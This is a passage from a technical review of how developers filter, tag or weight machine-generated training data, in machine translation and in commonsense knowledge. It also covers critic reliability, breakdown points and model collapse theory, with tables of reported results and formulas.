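COMETkiwi is a learned score that compares the translation directly with the source. The next term scores the round trip, and the one after it penalises copying. The last term, $m$, is 0.5 if the translation mixes languages and 0 otherwise. Without the copying penalty, the model left Chinese words in its English sentences. Without the language-mixing penalty, it sometimes chose the wrong language, and translated one Chinese sentence into Spanish instead of English. A round trip alone would not catch this error, because a Spanish translation can preserve the meaning as well as an English one.

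The full reward raised the model's average score for Chinese and English from 31.2 to 56.3, but the round trip contributed little of this gain. With COMETkiwi as the only measure of quality, the model reached 55.3. The model also started without instruction training, and the instruction-trained version scored 55.0 without any of these rewards. Half of the average comes from xCOMET, which belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETkiwi, so the evaluation may also overstate the gain.

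The round trip seems more useful for long documents, where models often skip whole passages without any visible sign. Cheng, She and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning*, built a system called LongDu that screens each translation before scoring it:

1. Cut the translation into overlapping windows, and run a language identifier on each.
2. If the share of windows in the wrong language exceeds a threshold, give the translation a reward of –1 and skip the remaining steps.
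3. Otherwise, translate the document back and compute its BLEU score against the original.
4. Add a fluency term, based on how probable the translation is according to the model as it was before this training.

Checking the text in windows can catch a passage left in the source language that a check on the whole document would miss. The fluency term discourages what Cheng and colleagues call "unnatural encoding", gibberish that the model can easily decode.

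Cheng and colleagues trained models to translate English documents of up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) into Chinese. Measured against translations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average BLEU score rose from 49.2 to 55.1. The model gained 3.5 points even on documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and a judge model from a different developer scored it higher at every length. A model specialised in translating single sentences improved greatly on short documents but remained useless on the longest ones, where it scored 0.3. The researchers also suspect that the training makes translations more literal.

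In their most direct test of information loss, a fixed model answered questions about each document after a round trip. The share of documents with at least one wrong answer fell from 24% to 17%. This test doesn't depend on wording, but the model under test also makes the return trip, so the test would miss any detail that model dropped and then guessed correctly.

### Related and independent models

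Oksanen measured how often a backward model guesses in this way. He took published manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, planted one error in each test sentence, and had a small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translate the sentences back into English. Some errors weakened an obligation. For example, an Estonian sentence about collecting used oil had "should" where the English manual has "must". A faithful backward model returns "should", and a reader can see the problem by comparing the two English texts.

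The original model preserved 94% of the weakened obligations. After Oksanen fine-tuned it on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer, it preserved only 30%. The fine-tuned model restored the missing "must" in 62% of cases, up from 3%. Across all the error types he could score reliably, detection fell from 87% to 67%. The usual quality scores rose, because a model that has learned typical manual text produces English closer to the reference.

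Part of the effect came from memorization. The fine-tuned model hid 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations in sentences close to its training text, compared with 37% to 49% in new sentences. Other languages often use a plain imperative where the English manuals have "must", so the model probably also learned from the training pairs to supply "must" regardless of the translation's wording.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the test. Suppose that translation wrongly weakens one obligation in ten, and that both models return "must" for 95% of the correct translations (both numbers are invented). Of the sentences that come back with "must", about one in 290 is mistranslated if the original model made the return trip, and about one in 15 if the fine-tuned model did. The fine-tuned model's check is therefore little better than no check, which would leave one in ten wrong. The value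 of a successful round trip depends on how often the backward model would return the original even from a wrong translation, so agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

A backward model that has trained on the forward model's output has the same weakness. It has seen each mistranslation paired with its original, and can learn to turn one into the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *SJTU-NICT's Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Systems*, addressed this in their entry for WMT20, an annual translation competition. The languages were German and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. Their filter works as follows:

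1. Translate a set of sentences with the forward model, and split the resulting pairs into halves A and B.
2. Train one backward model on A and another on B.
3. Have the model trained on A translate B back, and the model trained on B translate A back.
4. Keep the pairs whose round trip scores above 50 BLEU, and continue training on them.

Neither backward model scores a sentence that it trained on. Adding this step raised the test score from 53.2 to 54.5 for translation into Upper Sorbian and from 52.7 to 53.9 for translation into German. Li and colleagues report no result for the same filter without the split, so the gain may come from the extra training data rather than from scoring each sentence with a model that had not trained on it.

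Splitting stops a backward model from memorizing particular sentences, but both halves still come from the same forward model. If that model always translates "four" as *acht*, the error is in both halves, and both backward models learn to reverse it. A backward model from an unrelated source would be more likely to expose the error. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024), a study of Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, found that round-trip scores were lower when a different model made the return trip. We can't tell from the scores whether this is because a single model's errors partly cancel or only because unrelated models choose different words.

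Oksanen also trained EuroLLM to read the English and the translation together, without back-translation, and report any difference, using planted errors as examples. Detection rose from 22% to 90%, although the training data differed in other ways from the backward model's. The checker was much weaker on changes unlike those in its training, and missed every case in which a torque in newton metres (Nm) had become a force in newtons (N). It also raised false alarms on real text. Oksanen examined 20 unaltered Finnish passages that it had flagged, and only one differed in meaning from the English.

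## How strict should the filter be when data is scarce?

A translation model can improve when developers throw away more than nine-tenths of the synthetic pairs from a poor generator, but the same filter makes the model worse if the generator is good. The length of training also matters, because long training on a small set repeats the same examples many times.

### One filter, opposite results

Imankulova and colleagues tried ten thresholds for their round-trip filter. At each one, they trained a model on all the human pairs plus the synthetic pairs that passed. The table shows some of the results for Russian to Japanese, with about 10,000 human pairs, and for German to English, with about 4.5 million.

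| Threshold | Synthetic pairs kept (Russian–Japanese) | Test BLEU (Russian to Japanese) | Synthetic pairs kept (German–English) | Test BLEU (German to English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 0 | 18.71 | 0% | 20.58 |
| No filter | 160,760 | 17.05 | 100% | 24.86 |
| 0.1 | 16,595 | 19.80 | 74.74% | 24.52 |
| 0.3 | 9,213 | 19.69 | 43.09% | 22.65 |
| 0.5 | 2,870 | 19.35 | 16.18% | 22.28 |
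| 0.7 | 1,013 | 18.81 | 3.85% | 21.30 |
| 0.9 | 636 | 17.30 | 1.25% | 20.49 |
| 1.0 | 634 | 18.45 | 1.19% | 20.33 |

For Russian to Japanese, a threshold of 0.3 kept about 9,200 pairs and raised the score from 17.05 to 19.69. Requiring a perfect round trip gave 18.45, slightly below the score from the human pairs alone. For German to English, every filter did worse than no filter, and the strictest one eliminated the 4.3-point gain from back-translation.

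The Russian–Japanese scores are noisy. The training sets at thresholds 0.9 and 1.0 differ by only two synthetic pairs, yet the resulting scores differ by 1.15 points, presumably because of randomness in training. The significance tests don't account for this randomness, because they resample the 500 test sentences and not the training runs. So a one-point gap between neighbouring thresholds is weak evidence that one is better. The overall pattern is more trustworthy, because all five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 beat the human pairs alone on both the test set and the validation set used to choose a threshold.

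They also tried two other directions. For Japanese to Russian, the threshold that did best on the validation set was again 0.3, which kept only 2,094 synthetic pairs. The test score was still 13.34, compared with 9.01 without a filter and 9.53 without synthetic pairs. French to Malagasy, with 106,406 human pairs, fell in between. The loosest filter worked best there and gave 16.27, compared with 14.80 without a filter and 15.15 without synthetic pairs.

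Imankulova and colleagues attribute the reversal to the quality of the models. When most synthetic pairs are wrong, as with the Russian–Japanese models, filtering can prevent a lot of damage. When most pairs are usable and the flawed text is only on the input side, filtering can prevent less damage, and every rejected pair removes a human-written sentence from the training data. French to Malagasy was in between here too, with 44% of pairs passing the loosest threshold.

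The generator is probably only part of the explanation. The pairs for the Japanese-to-Russian system came from a Russian-to-Japanese model that scored 18.71 BLEU, while the model in the other direction scored only 9.53. BLEU scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the Russian-to-Japanese model was probably not the worse of the two. Even so, just 3% of its pairs passed the loosest threshold. The weaker model translated its output back into Russian, and errors at that step may have made the filter reject many good translations. The experiments also differ in their languages, texts and amounts of human data. Nobody has varied the generator alone and found the best threshold for each version.

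### Why more rounds stopped helping

After the first round, the researchers had 19,444 Russian–Japanese pairs, including the human ones. They retrained the models in both directions on these pairs, translated the 151,547 rejected Japanese sentences again, and filtered the results. The best validation score rose from 20.63 to 21.48. That model's test score was 19.20, slightly lower than in the first round, but the models at the other nine thresholds all scored above 20, so the second round probably helped a little. In the third round, no threshold beat 21.48 on the validation set, and the researchers stopped.

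They suspect that the model generating the pairs became weaker with each round, but the test score they measured for it rose from 9.53 to 9.78 and then to 11.78. Another possible explanation is that a pair stayed in the training set once it had passed, along with any mistakes in it, whereas Hoang and colleagues replaced all their synthetic pairs in every round. The sentences left for the third round had also failed twice, so they were probably harder than average.

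### What a strict filter leaves out

Short sentences are more likely to come back from a round trip intact because they have fewer words to mistranslate. In *Exploring Pair-Wise NMT for Indian Languages*, Akella, Allu and colleagues (2020) found that high thresholds filled their training data with short sentences. To keep some longer ones, they set the threshold for each language slightly above its average round-trip score. This kept 34,000 of 88,000 Tamil sentences, but only 140,000 of 4 million Hindi ones.

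A threshold tied to the average also adjusts to the quality of the models, so a weak generator doesn't leave the developer with almost nothing. But the best half of a very bad set may still be bad. Akella and colleagues improved on their starting model in eight of nine tests, but they also fine-tuned on human pairs and did not try the synthetic data unfiltered, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed. Li and colleagues dealt with the same problem by grouping sentences by length and giving each group its own threshold.

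A developer with plenty of untranslated text can replace the discarded pairs by generating more. At a threshold of 0.3, Imankulova and colleagues kept about one Russian–Japanese pair in 17, so by translating about 2.8 million Japanese sentences they could have ended up with 160,760 filtered pairs, as many as they had before filtering. This takes more computing time and doesn't remove the bias, because the filter would keep rejecting the same kinds of sentence.

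The threshold can also change during a loop. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) describes a filter that starts strict and loosens. In round $i$ it keeps the cleanest $\alpha \times N \times i$ pairs, where $N$ is the number of sentences and $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it keeps a tenth of the pairs in the first round and a fifth in the second. This suits a generator that improves from round to round. But the score measures the fluency of the machine-written side, and a wrong translation can score very highly on fluency, as happened when "I can sing" was translated as the Russian for "yes".

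### Two filters outside translation

Strict filtering has looked better in experiments on commonsense knowledge. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 6.5 million everyday inferences, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape", and trained a much smaller model on them. People labelled 10,000 of the inferences as acceptable or not, and the researchers used those labels to train and test a critic, which learned to reject statements such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt".

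| Inferences kept | Share that people accepted | Share of the small model's own inferences that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (all) | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

The small model improved with every increase in strictness, even though it went through its data only once and so trained on fewer examples each time. But by our calculation from the acceptance figures, the strictest filter discarded about 2.7 million acceptable inferences to remove 1.3 million unacceptable ones.

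The researchers had worried that the critic would keep only safe, similar statements. To check, they counted distinct inferences by removing those worded much like others about the same event. The strictest filter cut the number of distinct inferences by 54% and the total by 62%, so the remaining data was slightly more varied than before.

Two things may explain why strict filtering helped here but not in German-to-English translation. The small model learns to write the generated text, including its errors, as in self-training. Data also wasn't scarce, since even the strictest filter left four times as many inferences as a comparable human-written collection of 600,000. West and colleagues never tested a filter strict enough to make the model worse.

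*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) built on this work with two types of generated data. ChatGPT first replaced part of a statement with a general concept, for example "bar" with "social gathering place". Llama 2 then turned the concept into a new concrete case, such as "beer festival". Each type had its own critic and started with 6.18 million items, many of them repeated. There were 853,500 unique concepts and 676,700 unique cases. The table shows the share of items that each threshold removed.

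| Threshold | Concepts: all items | Concepts: unique items | Cases: all items | Cases: unique items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 55% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 74% | 64% | 44% |

The total number of items fell by almost the same amount for both types, but the number of unique items did not. If the critics had deleted items at random, the number of unique items would have fallen more slowly than the total, because a repeated item survives as long as one copy does. The concrete cases fit this pattern. Among the concepts, the number of unique items fell faster than the total, so the critic must have rejected rare concepts more often than common ones. Some of the rare concepts were presumably wrong, but we can't tell from these counts how many were merely unusual. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would have missed this difference between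 the two types.

At the strictest threshold, human acceptance rose from 82.6% to 97.2% for concepts and from 77.9% to 94.5% for cases. Models trained on the filtered data also did better at higher thresholds on all three tasks Wang and colleagues tested. They suspect that a threshold above 0.9 would do better still, but warn that too few cases could pass. Each round takes the accepted cases as its input, so the next round would have little new material and the process would converge too early.

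This warning rests on reasoning rather than results, because they ran the full loop only once. However, they put 10,000 generated cases through a second round and had annotators check 300 items of each type. Even before filtering, the annotators accepted 92.3% of the concepts and 85.5% of the cases, more than in the first round, and 58% of the concepts and 44% of the cases were new. The sample shows no sign of starvation, but one extra round without a stricter threshold was unlikely to produce any.

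### Labels and weights instead of a cut-off

A filter discards pairs just below its threshold and gives pairs just above it the same weight as the best ones. One alternative is to keep every pair and label its quality. Ramnath, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *HintedBT*, translated 23 million English sentences into Hindi, Gujarati and Tamil to train systems that translate into English. They scored each pair by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences and sorted the pairs into four groups of equal size. They put each pair's group tag before the machine-written sentence so that the system could learn to treat good and bad pairs differently.

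They compared this with filtering by the same score. For each language they tried at least six thresholds and kept the one that did best on validation data.

| BLEU into English from | Hindi | Gujarati | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 19.5 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| All synthetic pairs, no tags | 30.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| All synthetic pairs, one tag meaning "synthetic" | 30.2 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| All synthetic pairs, four quality tags | 31.2 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
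| Filtered synthetic pairs | 31.2 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Share of synthetic pairs that the filter kept | 87% | 43% | 22% |

Quality tags clearly beat filtering only in Gujarati. The two methods tied in Hindi, which isn't surprising, since the best filter there removed few pairs and even the lowest-quality group was good. People rated that group 4.05 on a scale from 0 to 6. The lowest-quality group scored 2.28 in Gujarati and 1.44 in Tamil, where filtering won.

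The Tamil human pairs were also the worst of the three sets, and Ramnath and colleagues think the many bad synthetic pairs interfered with learning from the good ones. The quality tags did not prevent this. When the researchers assigned the four tags at random, the Tamil score was 15.9, slightly higher than with the correct tags. In Gujarati, random tags lowered the score from 17.6 to 16.8, so the quality information did help there.

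Combining filtering and tagging worked best for Tamil. The researchers took the 5 million pairs that passed the filter, added a random 10 million of the 18 million rejected pairs, and tagged them all. This scored 16.6, compared with 16.4 for filtering alone. Adding 12 million rejected pairs instead lowered the score by 0.3. These differences are tiny, and when people compared translations from the two systems, the difference they saw was below what the researchers count as significant. Still, the combination scored over a point higher than tagging all 23 million pairs, so it seems worth discarding some of the rejected pairs before tagging the rest.

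Tagging has a practical advantage because the developer trains only one model, while searching for the best threshold means training a new one for each candidate. Tagging also doesn't require a very accurate critic. Ramnath and colleagues tried replacing their score with a simple round-trip score, which counted the three-letter sequences shared by the original and returned sentences. This score agreed less well with human judgements, but tagging by it still improved Gujarati by 2.8 points over untagged data, about the same as with the original score. Filtering Tamil by it gained 1.4 points, down from 2.3 with the original score. With so few comparisons this may be chance, but it makes sense that a rough score would be good enough to sort pairs into four groups and less reliable for deciding which to delete.

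Another alternative is to give each pair a weight. Khatri and Bhattacharyya (2020), in *Filtering Back-Translated Data in Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, worked with systems that have no human pairs at all. Such a system trains on small batches of synthetic pairs, here 32 at a time. If $s_i$ is the round-trip BLEU score of pair $i$ in a batch, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

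and the system minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(m_i \mid \hat{s}_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the human sentence and $\hat{s}_i$ its machine translation. A pair that scores 0.4 therefore has four times the influence of a pair that scores 0.1, and only a pair that scores zero drops out completely.

Khatri and Bhattacharyya added the weights to two existing systems and translated between English and each of French, German and Romanian. One system improved in five of the six directions, by 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU, but lost 0.9 from English to German. The other changed by less than 0.25 in every direction.

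Weighting also did harm early in training, when most of the synthetic pairs were poor. It probably could not help much at that stage because the weights in a batch always add up to 1. Two pairs that score 0.04 and 0.01 get the same weights as two that score 0.4 and 0.1, so a batch of uniformly bad pairs has as much influence as a batch of good ones. A fixed threshold would reject the bad batch. Khatri and Bhattacharyya normalised within batches to keep training steady, and because they thought it would be hard to pick a new threshold for each batch as the models changed.

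### Repeating a small clean set

When the length of training is fixed, a stricter filter makes the model repeat the remaining examples more often. Ramnath and colleagues, for example, trained every model for 300,000 steps, so a pair in the filtered Tamil set came up about four times as often as it would have in the full set. Each repetition teaches the model less, and at some point a new example of lower quality becomes more useful than repeating a good one.

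In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues measured this on models that match images to captions. They compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10% whose captions best fitted their images. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. The unfiltered set gave better results beyond 450 million examples, by which point each filtered pair had been used about 35 times.

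Their formula for the error of a model after $n$ examples is

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

where $a$ and $d$ are positive constants and $b$ is negative. The further $b$ is from zero, the faster the error falls, so $b$ measures how useful the data is. The researchers assume that usefulness halves after every $\tau$ repetitions, so an example that the model has already seen $k$ times has

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

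The best tenth of the data started with $b = -0.18$, and the fourth-best tenth with $b = -0.10$. If $\tau$ were 4 (an invented value), $b$ for the best tenth would shrink to $-0.09$ on the fifth pass, and fresh data from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful. In the actual measurements, the best tenth also fell behind after the fourth pass.

The best threshold therefore depends on the training budget. According to the fitted curves, a developer should keep the top 10% of pairs when training on up to 100 million examples, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. A threshold found in a short trial run will tend to be too strict for a long run.

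Later studies of language models found the same trade-off, though they disagree about how soon repetition becomes harmful. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained models of various sizes on a fixed total amount of text and varied how much of it was new. Their smallest ordinary model could repeat its data eight times with little damage. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, began to get worse at four repetitions, and after 32 they did worse than the ordinary models they had beaten on fresh text. In these experiments, one pass through unfiltered web pages was better than 32 passes through a strictly filtered set. Jha and colleagues think a filter between these extremes would probably beat both. They also found that mixing repeated academic papers with fresh web text reduced the damage from repetition, but mixing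 did not help with computer code, perhaps because code is less like web text.

Other results favour strictness. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) studied German, which has much less web text than English. It found that a one-billion-parameter model was still improving when its training on a small, strictly filtered set doubled from 100 to 200 billion tokens, well past four repetitions. Starting on more varied text and then switching to the strict set never quite matched using the strict set throughout. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. Repeating a well-filtered set could work well, but once the set had too little unique text for the size of the model, a single pass through the larger, looser set it came from was better. All of these models were trained from scratch, so the numbers of repetitions may not apply to fine-tuning, where a trained model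 needs far fewer examples.

When data is very scarce, it may be best not to filter at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text gave better results than the filtered versions after enough training. For a model with 15 million parameters, it never overtook most of them. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled into random order, presumably because related words still appeared in the same document.

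Critics may still be needed for generated training data, even with a large model and enough computing power. Shuffled documents and spam are easy to tell apart from good text, and a large model can learn to handle them separately. Mohri and colleagues point out that false text that looks like high-quality text could still do harm, but they found little of it on the web. Generated training data can contain a lot of it. For example, a fluent mistranslation looks like a correct translation, and a harmful response has the same form as a helpful one.

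## What does theory say about filtering with an unreliable critic?

The translation experiments often changed the generator, the critic and the amount of data together, which makes it hard to tell why one threshold worked better than another. Theory can vary them one at a time. It starts from three numbers:

- $p$ is the generator's error rate, the share of generated examples that are bad.
- $\phi$ (phi) is the share of good examples that the critic accepts.
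- $\psi$ (psi) is the share of bad examples that the critic accepts.

A perfect critic has $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. Using no critic is the same as setting both to 1. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues use the same symbols in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024).

### What gets through

Of all the candidates, a share $1-p$ is good and the critic accepts $\phi$ of those, while a share $p$ is bad and the critic accepts $\psi$ of those. The acceptance rate is therefore

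$$(1-p)\phi + p\psi$$

and the error rate among the examples kept is

$$\frac{p\psi}{(1-p)\phi + p\psi}$$

Suppose a model generates 10,000 candidates, of which 2,000 are bad ($p = 0.2$), and compare three invented critics:

| Critic | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Good kept | Bad kept | Total kept | Error rate among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 7,600 | 600 | 8,200 | 7.3% |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 100 | 4,100 | 2.4% |
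| Strict, with the generator's blind spots | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 11.1% |

A developer who saw only the totals, 4,100 and 4,500, could hardly tell the two strict critics apart. Yet the one with blind spots throws away 3,600 more good examples than the lenient critic and still leaves a higher error rate. Dividing the bad examples kept by the good ones shows why:

$$\frac{\text{bad kept}}{\text{good kept}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\psi}{\phi}$$

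Raising a critic's threshold lowers both $\phi$ and $\psi$, but the kept data becomes purer only if the ratio $\psi/\phi$ also falls. In a round trip, the ratio may not fall if the backward model has learned to turn *acht* into "four". A higher threshold will then reject more correct translations that come back in different words, while translations that wrongly use *acht* for "four" still pass.

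Asking a critic several times can lower the ratio if its mistakes are random. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers had one small model write answers and then judge each of them repeatedly. Its judgements became more accurate as the required majority increased. If our lenient critic makes random mistakes and a developer requires three favourable votes out of three, it accepts 86% of the good examples ($0.95^3$) and under 3% of the bad ones ($0.30^3$), and the error rate drops from 7.3% to 0.8%. But if the critic accepts the same 30% of bad examples every time, all 600 of them remain, and the error rate rises to 8.0% because the extra votes remove only good examples.

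The error rate $p$ also differs between prompts. On a hard prompt where 95% of the generator's attempts are bad, the strict critic without blind spots accepts about 7% of attempts, and 66% of those are bad. With one attempt per prompt, few such prompts enter the training data. With 32 attempts, 91% of such prompts produce at least one accepted response. Resampling therefore keeps hard prompts that a filter would otherwise drop, but it also lets in more of the critic's mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns of this effect in training for mathematical reasoning.

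### Model collapse and the breakdown point

Much of this theory grew out of research on model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on model-written data, usually over several rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. One cause of collapse is chance. If a model uses some rare construction in one text in 1,000 and writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the successor never sees that construction. Training on samples of a model's own output has no effect on average, but these losses accumulate because a lost construction is unlikely to return. Common remedies are to keep adding real data or to accumulate data over the rounds instead of replacing it.

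Feng and colleagues asked whether a critic could prevent collapse instead. They analysed a simple classifier that sorts data points into two classes. The points are real, but a generator supplies the labels and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The critic accepts or rejects each example independently of the others, and the supply of data is unlimited. The outcome then depends on which side of a breakdown point $p$ falls:

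$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The classifier trained on the kept data is as good as any classifier can be if $p$ is below $p^*$, but gets every answer wrong if $p$ is above $p^*$.

The breakdown point is where wrong labels start to outnumber right ones among the examples kept. Setting $p\psi = (1-p)\phi$ and solving for $p$ gives the same formula. With two classes, a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one, so a classifier trained on mostly wrong labels learns to reverse the classes. With unlimited data, even a tiny majority determines whether the classifier learns the classes correctly or in reverse.

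Our three critics have breakdown points of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.67, compared with 0.5 for no critic. With $p = 0.2$, the theorem therefore predicts a perfect classifier in all four cases, because the wrong labels are a minority and cancel out. The choice of critic matters more when data is limited. In simulations with a weak critic, Feng and colleagues got the best results from about 10,000 examples. More data made the classifier worse, presumably because it began to learn the critic's systematic mistakes.

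They also tested the idea on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that calculated eigenvalues, five numbers that characterise a 5 × 5 matrix. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the truth, and the transformer was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time. So the transformer often produced a correct answer but failed to select it.

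Feng and colleagues ran the training experiment with an artificial critic that accepted every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without filtering, a new model was worse than the generator even after training on 10 million generated answers, 50 times the generator's own training set. Filtering with a perfect critic nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of around 0.65. The researchers describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but the generator's accuracy was 20.2%, so its error rate was about 0.80. By our calculation, about two-thirds of the kept answers were still wrong when the new model overtook the generator. Many of these may have been near misses that the new model could still learn from, whereas the theorem assumes that every wrong label is the exact opposite of the truth.

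### A better model can be a worse critic

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They trained a fresh copy of Llama-2 on a selection of these summaries. In one version, Llama-3, fine-tuned on the whole collection, selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection was about as useful for training as a random one. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries by the same rule, the new model outperformed the one that had generated the summaries.

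The breakdown points the researchers calculated for the two selectors predicted this ranking. Skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to $\phi$ and $\psi$, which depend on how the critic judges one particular generator's output. A developer can estimate $\phi$ and $\psi$ before training from a sample with known answers.

Self-selection helped with the summaries but not with the eigenvalues, where the model had to choose among several answers to the same question. For the summaries, Llama-2 chose which articles to learn from, including many it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues think it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

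### The price of each kind of mistake

Experiments with language models suggest a gradual decline as errors increase, without a sudden breakdown. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,300 of its own solutions to introductory programming problems, along with a fixed set of reference solutions. They varied the share of the 1,300 that passed every test.

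| Share of programs that were correct | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on new problems (percentage points) | 7.39 | 6.32 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 1.89 |

Data that was half correct gave about half the gain, and the gain did not change abruptly when wrong programs became the majority. A program can be wrong in many ways, so the wrong ones mostly took up space in the training set rather than teaching the model an opposite answer. A harmful response in safety data might do more damage, since it teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

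They also compared the two kinds of critic error while keeping 944 programs in every training set. Rejecting three-quarters of the correct programs changed the result by only 0.03 points, but replacing a quarter of the kept programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. So a low $\phi$ does little harm if the developer can replace the good examples that the critic rejects. However, the researchers made sure that each problem kept the same number of examples, whereas an ordinary strict filter may drop hard problems entirely.

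### Filtering round after round

Suppose each new model reproduces the kept data exactly, and the developer then generates and filters again. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ stay the same, the ratio of bad examples to good ones is multiplied by $\psi/\phi$ in every round. Our strict critic with blind spots would reduce the error rate from 20% to 11.1%, then 5.9%, then 3.0%. Any critic that accepts good examples more often than bad ones would eventually bring the error rate close to zero.

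Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the share of bad answers changes over time according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\phi - \psi}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the critic's scores. Errors disappear if $\phi$ is larger than $\psi$ and take over if it is smaller. Otherwise the critic's mistakes only slow learning down. The starting error rate doesn't affect the outcome unless it is 100%, when the model has no good answers to reinforce. The breakdown point, by contrast, concerns a single round of training, in which a high error rate can overwhelm a useful critic. When Rad and colleagues added random mistakes to the scoring of Python programs, accuracy rose or fell as the equation predicts.

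But a critic with blind spots does not have a constant $\psi$. Suppose that ours always catches half of the bad examples and cannot distinguish the other half from good ones. Round one removes all the bad examples it can detect and leaves 4,000 good examples and 500 bad ones. In round two it accepts half of the good examples and half of the bad ones, so the error rate stays at 11.1%, and further rounds don't lower it. Systematic mistakes can even make reinforcement learning collapse, as they did in work by Egashira and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues cite.

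Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how $\psi$ changes with the generator. They had GPT-4o-mini judge solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions by a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 55% of those by the 14-billion-parameter version. Better models make subtler mistakes, so a fixed critic can become less reliable as the generator improves. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger critic, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, reduced $\psi$ from 42% to between 5% and 9%.

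They also ran a system that delivered a small model's solution if the critic accepted it, and a stronger model's solution otherwise. After each round, they retrained the small model on corrected versions of its rejected solutions. By the critic's judgment, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Retraining made the small model worse, which the theory of blind spots does not predict, and they ran the experiment only once. But the gap between the two error rates is far too large to be an accident of one run, and it could not be seen from the critic's scores alone.

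### Where the loop ends up

Yi and colleagues worked out what happens in the long run when the critic is biased. Their main proof is about linear regression, but a single average illustrates the idea. Suppose the true average is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a small sample gives an estimate of 105. The model generates new values around 105. The critic keeps those between 90 and 110, and the average of the kept values becomes the next estimate.

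With plenty of generated values, the estimate moves from 105 to about 101.4, and then to 100.4. A more lenient critic that keeps everything between 80 and 120 moves it to about 103.8, and then to 102.9. Both critics lead to 100, the centre of the interval, but the stricter one gets there faster. If both intervals were centred on 103, both critics would lead to 103. Yi and colleagues call the distance between the critic's centre and the truth its bias, and the narrowness of the interval its selectivity. Selectivity affects the speed, and the centre determines the destination:

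$$\mathbb{E}(\theta_k - \theta_c)^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}(\theta_0 - \theta_c)^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds, $\theta_c$ is the critic's centre, and $\rho$ is a number below 1 that is smaller for a stricter critic. The sampling noise vanishes if the number of kept examples keeps growing.

A biased critic can still help for a while. If the true value is 100 and filtering moves an estimate from 98 to 103, the estimate becomes more accurate until it reaches 100, then less accurate.

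Whether a single round helps depends on how good the first estimate was. If $n_0$ is the number of real values and $n_1$ the number of generated values kept, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

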